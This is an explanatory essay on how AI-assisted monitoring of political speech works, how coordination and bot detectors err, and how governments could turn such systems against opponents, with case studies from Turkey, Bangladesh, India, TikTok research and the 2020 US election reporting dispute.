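# When AI monitoring of political speech becomes a tool for incumbents

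## What the monitoring systems do and why holding office matters

AI monitoring of political speech uses software to collect what people write about politics online, sort it, and pick out posts or accounts for someone to act on. Governments, platforms, companies and researchers run such systems, mostly to find false claims, threats of violence, or accounts that work together while posing as strangers. A monitoring system includes staff as well as software. The staff matter because they usually decide what to do about the posts and accounts the software picks out.

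An incumbent is the party, leader or agency that holds public office and controls the state's staff, money and legal powers. Incumbents can use a monitoring system to spot a foreign hoax before polling day. They can also use it to find, silence or discredit people trying to vote them out, and the step from one use to the other can be small.

### One post, five steps

In a hypothetical country that votes on Sunday, Ana supports an opposition party. On Thursday evening she posts a message that a party organiser sent to a group chat: "The housing ministry has buried its own waiting-list figures. On Sunday we make them pay." Thirty other volunteers post the same message within the hour.

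First, the ministry's press team, or a firm it pays, collects posts by running a continuous search for "housing ministry" and "waiting list". The software pulls in Ana's post along with several thousand others. The incumbent chooses the search terms. Pamment's *RESIST 3*, the British government's handbook on disinformation for its communications staff, advises that watching hashtags, keywords and media outlets is often more appropriate than watching individuals. One of its worked examples is about false claims on local housing, and it lists "local political activists attempting to build support" among the people likely to spread them. The example covers only false claims, but a keyword search does not separate true claims from false ones, so it collects both.

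Next, software sorts the posts by topic or tone. Until recently this meant training a classifier on thousands of hand-labelled examples, then training it again whenever the rules changed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced free, downloadable models that instead take a written policy and a piece of text, and return a label with the reasoning behind it. Whoever runs the model writes the policy, so an incumbent who runs it sets the definition of harm. A policy against false statements about where and when to vote would not flag Ana, but one against "content that undermines confidence in public services" would, and changing the first into the second takes a few minutes of editing. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the new models, which are also too slow and take too much computing power to run easily over everything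 on a platform. With a similar internal tool, OpenAI uses small, fast models to choose what the larger one reads.

The system then links Ana's account to others. Software compares wording, timing and shared links, and finds thirty-one accounts that posted the same text in the same hour. This is coordinated behaviour, which means that accounts act together more closely than chance would explain, whether or not they hide it. Election campaigns do this routinely. Coordinated *inauthentic* behaviour, a term that Meta uses, is narrower because the accounts must also deceive others about who is behind them. The incumbent can set the threshold for what counts as a network, such as how many posts must match and how close together they must be. A lower threshold produces more false positives, which are genuine accounts or lawful posts that the system wrongly marks.

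Software can measure how closely posts match, but judging whether a post is false, coordinated or threatening requires context. Ana's post could be labelled false because the ministry insists that it published the figures, coordinated because there are thirty-one copies, or threatening because "make them pay" looks like a threat to a reader who doesn't have Sunday's election in mind. Pamment gives a fictional example of how an official might write up this kind of material. The official notes that members of a parents' association get angry with people who disagree, that several accounts seem to be working together, and that they have opened a closed group for concerned citizens. The official's assessment places the material between lawful misinformation and harmful speech. An official could write the same notes about real parents organising against a school closure.

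At this point the incumbent also decides who sees the output. In the handbook's scheme, a low-priority issue stays with the communications and monitoring staff, a medium one goes to senior staff and policy advisers, and a high one goes across government. Pamment wants the briefings to be usable by special advisers, who in Britain are ministers' political appointees. He also counts a trending issue that hurts "departmental reputation" as medium priority, which calls for a response. A briefing on a ministerial announcement should note which journalists and influencers have picked up disinformation about it. Much of this is normal press-office work. The handbook also says staff should not treat plain opinion as misinformation or act as arbiters of truth, and should mark how confident they are in each finding. These are real restraints, but the staff who apply them answer to ministers.

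In the last step, the ministry decides how to respond. It can do nothing, publish the figures again, report Ana's post to the platform, order its removal, pass her name to the police, or announce that it has uncovered a fake campaign. The incumbent's power at this step lies in setting the penalty, which can range from none to prison. Turkey's 2022 law against disinformation carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists.

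### Flags and takedown orders

Flagging a post means reporting it to a platform, which then decides whether it breaks the platform's own rules. A takedown order is a demand to remove or block content, with a legal penalty for refusal. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), on terrorist content, provides for both. National authorities and Europol, the EU's police agency, may refer a post to a platform for "voluntary consideration", and the platform makes the final decision. A removal order gives the platform one hour to remove or block the content. Platforms that persistently fail to comply can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover.

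The order is harsher than a flag, so it comes with more protection. The authority must give reasons, and both the platform and the author can challenge the order in court or ask the authority in the platform's home country to review it. However, the issuing authority can tick a box on the order form that stops the platform from telling the author, for reasons of public security. Ana's post should be safe from this law, which excludes radical or polemical views on sensitive political questions from its definition of terrorist content. A flag is only a suggestion, so it doesn't require these procedures, and Ana may never learn that an official made it.

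The EU's Digital Services Act creates a middle case, in which government bodies, like private organisations, can apply to become "trusted flaggers". Platforms must give priority to trusted flaggers' notices about illegal content, but they still decide what to do about them (van de Kerkhof, 2025, *Article 22 Digital Services Act*). The wording of the law does not settle how free a company feels to refuse a flag from a government that also regulates it.

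### A few words' difference

Dual use is the property of a tool that serves a protective purpose and a repressive one with little or no change. For a monitoring system the change can be a few words. Suppose that an analyst at the housing ministry can run either of these queries:

- "This text makes a false claim about the housing ministry."
- "This text is attacking the housing ministry."

The query about attacks follows a real template. *Political DEBATE* (2024), which presents a family of classifiers for political text, lists recommended fill-in-the-blank statements, including "This text is attacking (person or group)" and "The author of this text supports (politician or policy position)". Researchers now also use general-purpose language models for this job. The prompt in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) has a blank for a policy issue, and the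 model answers "support", "oppose" or "neutral". In *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026), a model sorts posts about that election into pro, anti and neutral, scoring 0.81 against human labels, where 1 would be perfect. Scholars have good uses for these tools, but a ministry could look for attacks on itself just by putting its own name in the blank.

The query about attacks is also the easier of the two to answer, because hostility can be recognised from the words of a post. To identify a false claim, someone has to know facts outside the post, such as whether a ministry really published the figures it cites. An office that searches for false claims and gets poor results could drift towards collecting hostile posts without anyone having decided to watch the opposition.

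A better classifier does not remove the problem, because someone still has to decide where criticism ends. In *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis*, Revilla, Fernández-de-Retana and colleagues (2026) built a model to separate criticism of mainstream views on Covid-19 from conspiracy theories, and tested it on 5,000 Telegram messages already labelled as one or the other. It scored 0.93. That score measures agreement with the labels, so a government that wrote the labelling rules could get a high score for a very partisan line. Revilla and colleagues designed their model to show which people and groups named in a message drove its decision. They argue that a classifier that cannot show why it flagged a message "offers no basis for appeal, audit, or oversight". Such an explanation would help Ana contest a mistake, but it would not help her much against a rule that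 the ministry wrote with her party in mind.

### What office adds

Anyone can buy the early steps of collection, sorting and network analysis from commercial services. Ana's party could subscribe to the same dashboard as the ministry, and could even flag posts. But the party cannot fine a platform, send the police to someone's house, or issue a denial that carries the authority of the state.

Turkey shows how useful that last power is, even without advanced software. The columnist Tolga Şardan wrote about a report on judicial corruption that he said the national intelligence agency had prepared. The Center for Combating Disinformation, part of the presidency's communications directorate, denied that the report existed, so an arm of the presidency was ruling on a claim about the state's conduct. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists, police searched Şardan's house and a court in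 Ankara jailed him pending trial under the disinformation law.

This danger is called capture, which means that a body or tool meant to serve the public comes to benefit those in office. It can happen without an order to target the opposition. A rule that counts damage to a department's reputation as harm will gradually lead to capture, because opposition parties damage departments' reputations when they campaign. One legal defence is to separate the people who make the judgement from those who benefit from it. Under the European Union regulation, the authorities that issue removal orders may not seek or take instructions from any other body, though they remain subject to ordinary constitutional supervision.

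The powers also outlast the people who hold them. In Bangladesh, Sheikh Hasina's government routinely cut internet access during opposition rallies, until a mass uprising removed her in August 2024. In *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the latest annual survey from the American advocacy group Freedom House, Vesteinsson (2026) reports that Bangladesh had the year's largest improvement in internet freedom, but that the interim government which replaced Hasina sometimes used her methods against her side. It banned her party, the Awami League, from the February 2026 election. As of May 2026, more than 280 journalists faced politicised charges, most of them over coverage that looked too favourable to the party.

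### Three ways to hurt an opponent

Removal is the most visible harm. If the platform takes Ana's post down on Thursday night and restores it on appeal on Tuesday, after the election, the post comes back too late to inform voters.

Identification and punishment affect the person behind the post. Someone connects the account to Ana's name, and she loses a job or a visa, or the police visit her. In the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, lawmakers made it a crime to spread AI-generated disinformation, with an exception for journalism. Vesteinsson reports that in May 2026 the authorities used the law to detain two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. In at least 57 of the 72 countries in Freedom House's 2025 survey, a record, people faced arrest or prison for what they had said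 online about social, political or religious topics, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*. That figure doesn't show how many of the arrests began with software, because it includes them regardless of how the police found the post.

The remaining harm is to declare the support fake. The ministry announces that it has found a network of thirty-one accounts pushing identical text, and that the opposition's online following is bought. Ana keeps her account and isn't charged with anything, but her party can no longer point to her as evidence that people agree with it. The ministry needs neither a platform's cooperation nor a court to do this, although a court that accepts such a claim can do far more damage than a press release. The weak point is attribution, which means establishing who runs or pays for a campaign rather than whether one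 exists. Matching text shows that the accounts acted together, but not who paid for it, if anybody did. Pamment tells officials that they may have high confidence that a post is disinformation and low confidence about who is behind it, but a minister in front of cameras can easily leave out the uncertainty about who is responsible.

### What a state needs to see

Governments should still watch for disinformation and online abuse, because with no monitoring at all they would learn of it late, or from the people responsible. According to Pamment, the Russian-led operation Doppelgänger published 7,983 articles between May 2023 and July 2024, used automated accounts to spread them, and reached audiences in nine countries. A related operation ran at least 23 sham news sites, using language models to plagiarise, translate and edit the articles. After the fatal stabbings of children in the English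 town of Southport in July 2024, a post with false claims about the attacker reached almost four million users, and within five days there was unrest in ten cities. Incumbents are sometimes victims too. In a 2024 review of Moldovan Facebook posts with gender-discriminatory language, 90% targeted the president, Maia Sandu.

An honest finding can also suit the people in office. Doppelgänger's material on the 2024 American election favoured Republican candidates while a Democrat was president, so an official who reported this accurately was reporting help for the opposition. Many real Americans were saying similar things for their own reasons. Exposing the foreign accounts protects voters, but treating everyone who agreed with them as part of the operation would repeat the third harm. Much the same evidence could prompt either response.

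### Grading the evidence

Accusations of misuse are common, but the evidence behind them varies widely. The strongest evidence is documented action against an opposition party or its supporters, such as the ban on the Awami League. But a government can ban a party without monitoring software, so each case needs separate evidence of whether software played a part.

The next grade down is documented monitoring of critics, including cases where the state went on to punish them. Turkey's prosecutions of journalists belong here. Bianet's *Journalism groups call on Turkey to abolish disinformation law* reports that at least 83 journalists have been charged 114 times since the law took effect in October 2022. That is strong evidence of repression, but a government's critics are not necessarily its electoral opponents. A reporter who exposes corrupt judges may vote for the ruling party or not vote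 at all, and a case against her does not by itself show that the incumbent gained at the polls.

The weakest grade covers misuse that is possible but not shown. In May 2026, the National Bureau of Investigation in the Philippines asked Congress for a clear legal basis to monitor and pursue troll farms, fake accounts and deceptive AI-generated content (Escosio, 2026, *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*). The stated aim is protective, but the power could also be misused, depending on who wrote the search terms and who read the results.

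## How coordinated accounts are detected and how often detection errs

Early tools for finding covert campaigns checked each account separately to see whether it was a bot, meaning an account run by a program. Campaign operators then began mixing bots with accounts run by people, and researchers turned to the links between accounts, according to *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates Telegram discussions to test detectors. Many current methods follow a recipe that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues set out for Twitter (now X) in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), in which software compares accounts based on choices people make.

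### The comparison, step by step

An analyst guesses what a hidden campaign would do and uses that guess to choose the trace, which is the piece of behaviour that the software will compare. The trace might be a link, an image, a sequence of hashtags, or the half-hour in which an account posted. The analyst drops accounts with very little activity, because two people who each posted once at nine o'clock could easily have done so by chance.

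The software then turns each account into a list of numbers, called a vector, with one number for every trace in the data. Each number starts as a count of how often the account used that trace. Thousands of strangers share the same front-page story, so the software reduces the weight of popular traces. The usual weighting is called TF-IDF:

weight = (times the account used the trace) × log(all accounts ÷ accounts that used the trace)

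Suppose the housing ministry's analyst collects 1,000 accounts and compares three of them, belonging to Ana, the opposition volunteer; Ben, another volunteer; and Carla, who has never met either. In the collection, 100 accounts shared a news story about housing, so each share of it counts as log₁₀(1,000/100) = 1. Only 10 accounts shared the party's leaflet and only 10 shared a certain petition, so each of those shares counts as log₁₀(1,000/10) = 2.

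| | News story (1 per share) | Party leaflet (2 per share) | Petition (2 per share) | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 share | 2 shares | 1 share | (1, 4, 2) |
| Ben | none | 2 shares | 1 share | (0, 4, 2) |
| Carla | 3 shares | none | 1 share | (3, 0, 2) |

Next the software computes the cosine similarity of each pair. The result is 1 if two accounts used the same traces in the same proportions and 0 if they had none in common:

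similarity(A, B) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²))

- Ana and Ben: (0 + 16 + 4) ÷ (√21 × √20) = 0.98
- Ana and Carla: (3 + 0 + 4) ÷ (√21 × √13) = 0.42
- Ben and Carla: (0 + 0 + 4) ÷ (√20 × √13) = 0.25

The analyst keeps only the pairs that score above a threshold, then groups accounts into clusters if they are linked directly or through other accounts. At a threshold of 0.9, Ana and Ben form a cluster and Carla is left out. At 0.4, the link between Ana and Carla also remains, which puts Carla in the same cluster as Ben even though she hardly resembles him.

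In two of their five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept the most similar 0.5% of links between accounts. This cutoff always flags some accounts, whether or not anyone is running a campaign, because any collection of accounts has a most similar 0.5% of links. The researchers recommend that a person inspect the clusters, and they state that the method "does not characterize the intent or authenticity of the coordination".

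The results show why the inspection matters. In tweets from before the 2018 American midterm elections, the largest cluster on one day in October contained 404 accounts, all of which had used Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever gun violence killed someone. The software correctly identified these accounts as coordinated, but a gun-control campaigner might call that a petition, while an official in the Trump administration might have called it a bot network. In data on the 2019 Hong Kong protests, the method found one cluster posting images in support of the protesters and two posting images against them. A government with the same results could have announced only the clusters it disliked.

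### Video, and text that never repeats

Copied links and hashtags are easy to compare on Twitter. Coordination is harder to detect on TikTok because users constantly reuse each other's clips and music. Still, TikTok has become an obvious place to look since reports that someone paid accounts there to promote a candidate in Romania's 2024 election.

Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, studied 24,463 TikTok videos from the two weeks before Germany voted in the June 2024 European Parliament election. They built a separate network for each kind of trace, including hashtags, music, spoken words and images. Some clusters looked suspicious, including one where usernames were typically a woman's first name and some digits, and most of the accounts posted only around the election. But the networks also picked up ordinary campaigning by Volt, a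 small party, and people who used a party's hashtag to criticise it. Some videos matched only because they contained long stretches of black screen.

Music caused the most trouble for detection because TikTok suggests tracks to people as they post, and about half the users in the data used the same track as another user at least once. One large cluster formed around "L'amour Toujours", a song popular on the German right. Wohlert and colleagues saw no clear signs of automation in this cluster and thought the song might simply unite supporters. They tuned their audio and video thresholds on 20 pairs of videos that two people labelled by hand, a very small sample for judging thousands of accounts.

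Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, applied a similar method to about 793,000 videos on the 2024 American presidential election. Their best evidence came from 68 accounts that used identical hashtags in the same order. All the usernames began with the name of one candidate, the posts appeared less than five minutes apart, and the videos carried the same watermark. More than a third of the videos had an AI-generated voice. So many separate signs make central control likely, but none shows who was in control.

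Other traces gave unreliable results. When Luceri and colleagues compared what people said in the videos, they could not isolate a suspicious group at any threshold, because so many users had included the same rally footage and news clips. When they compared replies, they found a cluster of committed partisans who argued with the other side and had nothing else in common. A careless analyst, or one under pressure from a minister, could have reported that cluster as a coordinated network. Luceri and colleagues warn that such tools could mislabel genuine activism and be used to suppress dissent.

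Another approach is to train a classifier on accounts already linked to coordinated campaigns. *ALETHEIA* (2025) does this for Reddit and X, with a neural network that uses both an account's connections and its language. Its examples of campaign accounts come from lists that the platforms released. A classifier trained on such lists learns to find the kinds of campaign that platforms have already caught, and it will tend to repeat any bias in what they chose to investigate.

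Language models make the problem worse because they can reword every message in a campaign or translate it into another language. *TeleTwin* notes that this removes much of the shared text at no cost. Pacheco and colleagues anticipated paraphrasing but expected campaigns to keep using the same hashtags. A covert operator who uses a language model no longer matches on text, but Ana and her thirty fellow volunteers, who pasted a message from a group chat, still do. If detectors keep relying on copied text, a growing share of the accounts they flag will belong to people who were not trying to hide.

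### Volunteers who look like a network

During India's 2019 general election, supporters of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) behaved in the way these detectors are designed to catch. For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined 664 WhatsApp groups that backed the party or its leader, Prime Minister Narendra Modi. They found messages with a hashtag, a time to post it and a link to a document of ready-written tweets.

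One message scheduled #ModiMeinHaiDum, a hashtag praising Modi's strength, for 9 a.m. on 19 March. Within five minutes, 68 users had posted almost 500 of the tweets prepared in a document for the campaign. By 9:30 the hashtag was trending across India on Twitter, and it kept trending until the late afternoon. Jakesch and colleagues found 75 campaigns of this kind, and 69 of them trended nationally. On average, only 141 people per campaign copied tweets from such a document.

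A similarity network would put those 141 people in one tight cluster, but Jakesch and colleagues found no evidence that anyone paid them. Most joined only one or two campaigns, whereas paid posters and bots would probably have joined many more. There was also a professional core. The 3% of participants who took part in more than five campaigns posted 21% of the copied tweets, and 16 of the 50 most active accounts belonged to self-described members of the BJP's social media arm. Modi's official app also let users post the prepared tweets for 42 of the 75 campaigns. So the party was steering the campaigns, but most participants were real supporters who volunteered.

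The evidence for this came from the WhatsApp messages, the app and a manual reading of people's profiles. The tweets alone were not enough, because the tweets, their timing and every similarity score could have been identical if the party had paid all 141 people. Copied text also could not show whether the accounts met Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

The estimated size of the operation also depended on the threshold for repeated text. Jakesch and colleagues measured how many tweets repeated each other in other hashtags that known participants had used. Counting hashtags with more than 20% repeated text gave 1,131 probable campaigns, while a 35% threshold gave 624. Both counts are defensible, but a politician who wanted to alarm the public would quote the higher one.

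Similar messages also appeared in groups supporting the opposition Indian National Congress. An incumbent party that ran this kind of software would therefore find both its own volunteers and its opponents', and could choose which to expose.

### A small error rate in a large population

Covert accounts make up a small share of all accounts on most platforms. When this share, called the base rate, is low, even a good detector will mostly flag the wrong people.

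A hypothetical platform has 10 million accounts, of which 50,000 are covert. Its detector catches 90% of the covert accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- Covert accounts marked: 90% of 50,000 = 45,000
- Genuine accounts marked: 1% of 9,950,000 = 99,500
- Share of marks that are right: 45,000 ÷ 144,500 = 31%

More than two-thirds of the marked accounts are genuine, even though the detector clears 99% of genuine accounts. If only 5,000 accounts were covert, the detector would mark 4,500 of them along with 99,950 genuine ones, so about 4% of the marked accounts would be covert. In the original example, wrongly marking only 0.1% of genuine accounts would raise that share to 82%, but a stricter threshold usually misses more covert accounts.

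The 90% and the 1% are not enough to work out how likely it is that a particular marked account is covert, even if vendors and officials report both figures honestly. A minister also needs an estimate of the base rate, the share of all accounts that are covert, which is hard to get because covert accounts try to avoid detection.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer, a tool that scored Twitter accounts from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to be bots. Hundreds of academic papers mentioned it. They ran 4,134 accounts through Botometer daily for three months in 2019. They deliberately chose easy cases, including the official accounts of German and American legislators and bots that openly described themselves as bots. They then resampled the data to imitate a population in which 15% of accounts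 are bots, an estimate from earlier research on Twitter.

At a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study had used, 41% of the accounts Botometer classed as bots were human, and it missed about 80% of the real bots. On a set that combined German politicians with mostly English-language bots, 76% of the accounts it classed as bots were human. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked by hand the 27 politicians it had wrongly classed as bots and found automation in only one account, whose owner had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter as well. Most of the others had not been tweeting much.

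The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 7.4% of the German politicians scored both above and below the 0.76 threshold at least once, so whether the tool classified them as human depended on when they were checked.

They tested version 3 of Botometer, and its makers had released a better one by the time the study appeared, but the same arithmetic would apply to any successor. Their assumed base rate of 15% also favored the tool. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.5%, as on the invented platform, only about 4% of the marks would be correct. Even a perfect bot detector would not show whether accounts are coordinated. In two of the three case studies where Pacheco and colleagues could check bot scores, most of the coordinated accounts looked human.

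### Equal parties, unequal errors

The 99,500 wrongly marked accounts may be spread unevenly. Suppose 4,975,000 of the invented platform's 9,950,000 genuine users support the governing party and the rest support the opposition, and that the detector wrongly marks 0.5% of the governing party's supporters and 1.5% of the opposition's.

| | Genuine supporters | Wrongly marked | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
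| Governing party | 4,975,000 | 0.5% | 24,875 |
| Opposition | 4,975,000 | 1.5% | 74,625 |
| Both | 9,950,000 | 1.0% | 99,500 |

The system wrongly marks three opposition accounts as coordinated for every one it wrongly marks from the governing party. The totals are the same as before, so an auditor who checked only the overall error rate would see no change.

A gap like this can arise without anyone intending it, for example if one party's volunteers paste messages from group chats and the other party relies on television. In India in 2019, a detector of copied text might well have affected the governing party more, since it had the larger operation. Language can also cause a gap. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that Botometer scored a random bot above a random American politician 93% of the time, but above a random German politician about 77% of the time, using largely the same bots. A detector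 trained on the majority's language could have the same problem with a party whose supporters mostly write in a minority language.

The remedy is to test the detector on people known to be genuine supporters of each party and publish a separate error rate for each party. This requires checking people by hand, and the office that runs the detector may not want to know whether it wrongly flags one party's supporters more often.

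### Suspensions after the 2020 American election

Counting how often a platform acts against each side is not enough to tell whether its rules are biased. Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues show why in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (*Nature*, 2024). They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half had used #Trump2020 at least once, and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to 1.

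The researchers then looked at what the two groups had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy 60 news sites were. Conservatives often regard fact-checkers as biased, so the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced panels of ordinary people. By both sets of ratings, users in the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as users in the other group.

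The balanced panels are the most persuasive part because they address the objection that the definition of low quality was itself partisan. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found a smaller gap in the same direction on Community Notes, where X's users write corrections to posts. Under this system, which requires agreement from a diverse range of users, 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats were judged misleading.

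A rule that ignores politics can still affect one party's supporters more than another's. Suppose a platform suspends 20% of the accounts that often share unreliable links and 2% of all others. If 60% of one party's supporters often share such links, the platform will suspend 12.8% of that party's supporters. If only 15% of the other party's supporters do, it will suspend 4.7% of that party's supporters, so the first party loses accounts at almost three times the rate of the second.

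Mosleh and his colleagues say that the gap in suspensions is not evidence of bias by Twitter, but that their analysis does not rule out some bias. Equal numbers of suspensions would not rule it out either, since a platform could reach them by being lenient with the side that breaks the rules more often. It is more useful to compare users on different sides who did the same things.

For an incumbent, the choice of rule matters as much as its enforcement. A ban on posting identical text within an hour would hurt a party that depends on volunteers like Ana, while a ban on undisclosed payments to influencers would hurt a party with more money. Neither ban names a party, and officials could enforce either impartially. But a government that knows how each side campaigns can pick the rule that hurts its opponents more, and enforcement statistics would not reveal the motive.

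### Language models as judges

A platform or ministry that cannot afford panels may ask a language model to rate sources or posts instead. This brings back the doubt about political bias that the balanced panels had removed. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) summarises research in which models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. It also notes that many studies of models' politics do not replicate, and that a model can lean left on one topic and right on another.

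In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) added a short introduction to each of 5,000 harmless comments, presenting it as part of a discussion about Republicans, Democrats or something nonpolitical. They then asked models whether the comments were toxic. With Llama 3.1, a free model from Meta, the Republican framing raised the false positive rate by 1.06 percentage points over the neutral framing, and the Democratic framing raised it by 0.18 points. With GPT-4, the increases were 0.16 points and zero.

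These effects are small, but on a million harmless comments of each kind, the Llama gap would mean 8,800 more comments wrongly marked on the Republican side. It's less clear who would be harmed, because a comment in a discussion about Republicans may come from a Republican or from someone criticising them.

The person who writes the model's instructions can cause a much larger shift. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, told models to adopt the persona of someone with strong political views, left or right, and then to pick out hateful content. The largest text model they tested, a bigger version of Llama 3.1, favoured whichever side its persona belonged to:

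| Target of the content | Marked as hateful with a left-wing persona | Marked as hateful with a right-wing persona |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |

The smallest model, by contrast, marked more content as hateful when given a left-wing persona, whoever the target was. Civelli and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more partisan because they are better at adopting a persona, although they tested too few models to be sure. All the models in both experiments are well behind those on sale in late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

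A ministry is unlikely to write "you are a loyal supporter of the government" into its instructions, where a court or a journalist might find it. But the experiment also shows that a standard accuracy check could easily miss such a line. On a general hate speech test, the larger Llama model scored about the same with a persona (0.783 on average) as without one (0.780).

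## United States, 2020 to 2024: officials reporting posts to platforms

In the 2020 U.S. presidential election, people rather than classifiers chose most of the posts that officials and researchers reported to platforms. They used software to search public posts and track their reports. The legal dispute that followed was about a later step, when an official asks a company to review someone's post.

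### Who sent reports

Almost 10,000 state and local offices run American elections. In 2020, no federal agency was responsible for correcting domestic false claims about voting. A county official who found one could send it to the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that runs an information-sharing network for election offices, and the Center passed it to the platform. The Center received funding from the Department of Homeland Security, according to ADN America, a news outlet critical of the arrangement.

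The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helped officials report posts to platforms. Until mid-2022 it also forwarded other people's reports to platforms, a practice known as switchboarding. Its messages typically said that CISA would not favour or penalise a company for what it did with the information, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024).

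Researchers joined this network in July 2020 as the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of centres at Stanford and the University of Washington, the analysis company Graphika and a research lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. The idea came from four students who had interned at CISA, and the founders presented it to the agency before the launch. In the week before the election, the Partnership had 120 analysts, many of them students, working in shifts. Staff from Facebook, Google, Twitter, TikTok and several other companies could log in to its tracking system.

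*The Long Fuse* (2021), the Election Integrity Partnership's final report, follows one case through that system. On 13 October 2020, a civil society group sent in a tip about a Facebook post that gave voters well-meant but misleading advice about a mark that, in some states, simply denotes a follow-up. The tip became a ticket, the Partnership's term for an entry in its system. A junior analyst answered a standard list of questions, archived the post, and found that other people had pasted the same text on other platforms. A senior analyst then tagged Facebook and Twitter so that their staff could see the ticket and check the post against their own rules. A manager added the Center for Internet Security, which could warn election officials. Another analyst watched the ticket until both platforms had replied, then closed it.

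The people who pasted this advice were trying to help, and their text matched for the same reason that Ana's fellow volunteers' text did. The account of the ticket includes no step where anyone told them about the report.

### What the platforms did with them

The Election Integrity Partnership handled 639 tickets between 3 September and 19 November 2020. Its own analysts opened 79% of them, and the Center for Internet Security, mostly relaying reports from election officials, opened 16%. Tickets also came from the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign disinformation, and from outside groups, including the Democratic National Committee and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The Partnership does not list the Republican National Committee among the groups that filed.

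The tickets contained 4,832 links to posts and other material on five large platforms. On 7 December, a program visited every link to see what had become of it:

| Result | Share of links |
|---|---|
| No visible action | 65% |
| Platform added a label | 21% |
| Content gone | 13% |
| Content hidden behind a warning | 1% |

Platforms appeared to act on about 35% of the links, mostly by adding a label. The true figure could be lower, because the program could not tell whether a post had been removed by the platform or deleted by its author. It could also be higher, because the program could not detect when a platform had quietly shown a post to fewer people. The share of links that were gone was unusually high on TikTok, at 64%.

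### The charge of censorship by proxy

Missouri and Louisiana sued the federal government in May 2022, and five social media users later joined them. They argued that officials had pressured platforms into suppressing speech that the First Amendment protects from the government. Their charge was censorship by proxy, in which an official gets a private company to silence a critic whom the official may not silence directly.

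Some of the Partnership's own writing lends support to the charge. The Partnership wrote that the First Amendment would probably rule out law enforcement action against domestic election falsehoods, and it described the limits on federal agencies as "a critical gap for non-governmental entities to fill". Its founders saw those limits as a reason for outsiders to do the work, though a critic could reasonably see that work as a way around the Constitution.

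Matt Taibbi and other journalists behind the Twitter Files, a series of reports based on the company's internal documents, filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. They had presented Twitter's regular contact with officials as a system of censorship. Representative Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, also filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. In May 2024 that committee's staff published a report on how the Biden White House had dealt with technology companies. The House Republican Policy Committee wrote in a summary that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon changed their moderation policies as a direct result of White House pressure.

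The House staff's most specific evidence concerns the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. Facebook had been demoting posts that supported the theory, and in February 2021 it began removing them. A Facebook executive explained that the company had done so "because we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more". Facebook later reversed the policy. Justice Samuel Alito cited this episode in his dissent in *Murthy* and added that the FBI and the Department of Energy had since judged the theory probably correct.

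The charge combines two episodes that happened under different presidents:

| Period | What happened | President |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2020 | The Partnership and CISA report election posts | Trump |
| 2021 | White House officials press platforms over Covid-19 posts | Biden |
| Mid-2022 | CISA stops forwarding reports | Biden |
| June 2024 | The Supreme Court rules in *Murthy* | Biden |
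| January 2025 | An executive order condemns federal censorship | Trump |
| March 2026 | The two sides settle the Missouri case | Trump |

In 2020, CISA was part of Trump's administration, but the reporting system worked largely against claims from his side. The Partnership found that accounts belonging to Trump and his family were among the most persistent spreaders of false claims. That makes 2020 a poor example of a president using monitoring against opponents. The events of 2021 are a better example, because White House staff complained about posts that criticised the government's vaccine policy.

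### How well the defence holds up

Defenders of the system reply that platforms often refused. The Partnership's figures support this, as does the court record, which shows that platforms told White House officials several times that a post broke no rule. But a platform that refused to remove a post could still impose a lesser penalty. When the White House complained about a video in which the broadcaster Tucker Carlson questioned a vaccine, Facebook answered that the video did not qualify for removal but that the company would demote it.

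The defenders also point out that the researchers could not compel anyone, and it is true that the Partnership could not fine a platform or change the law. This defence is weaker for the White House, whose staff publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

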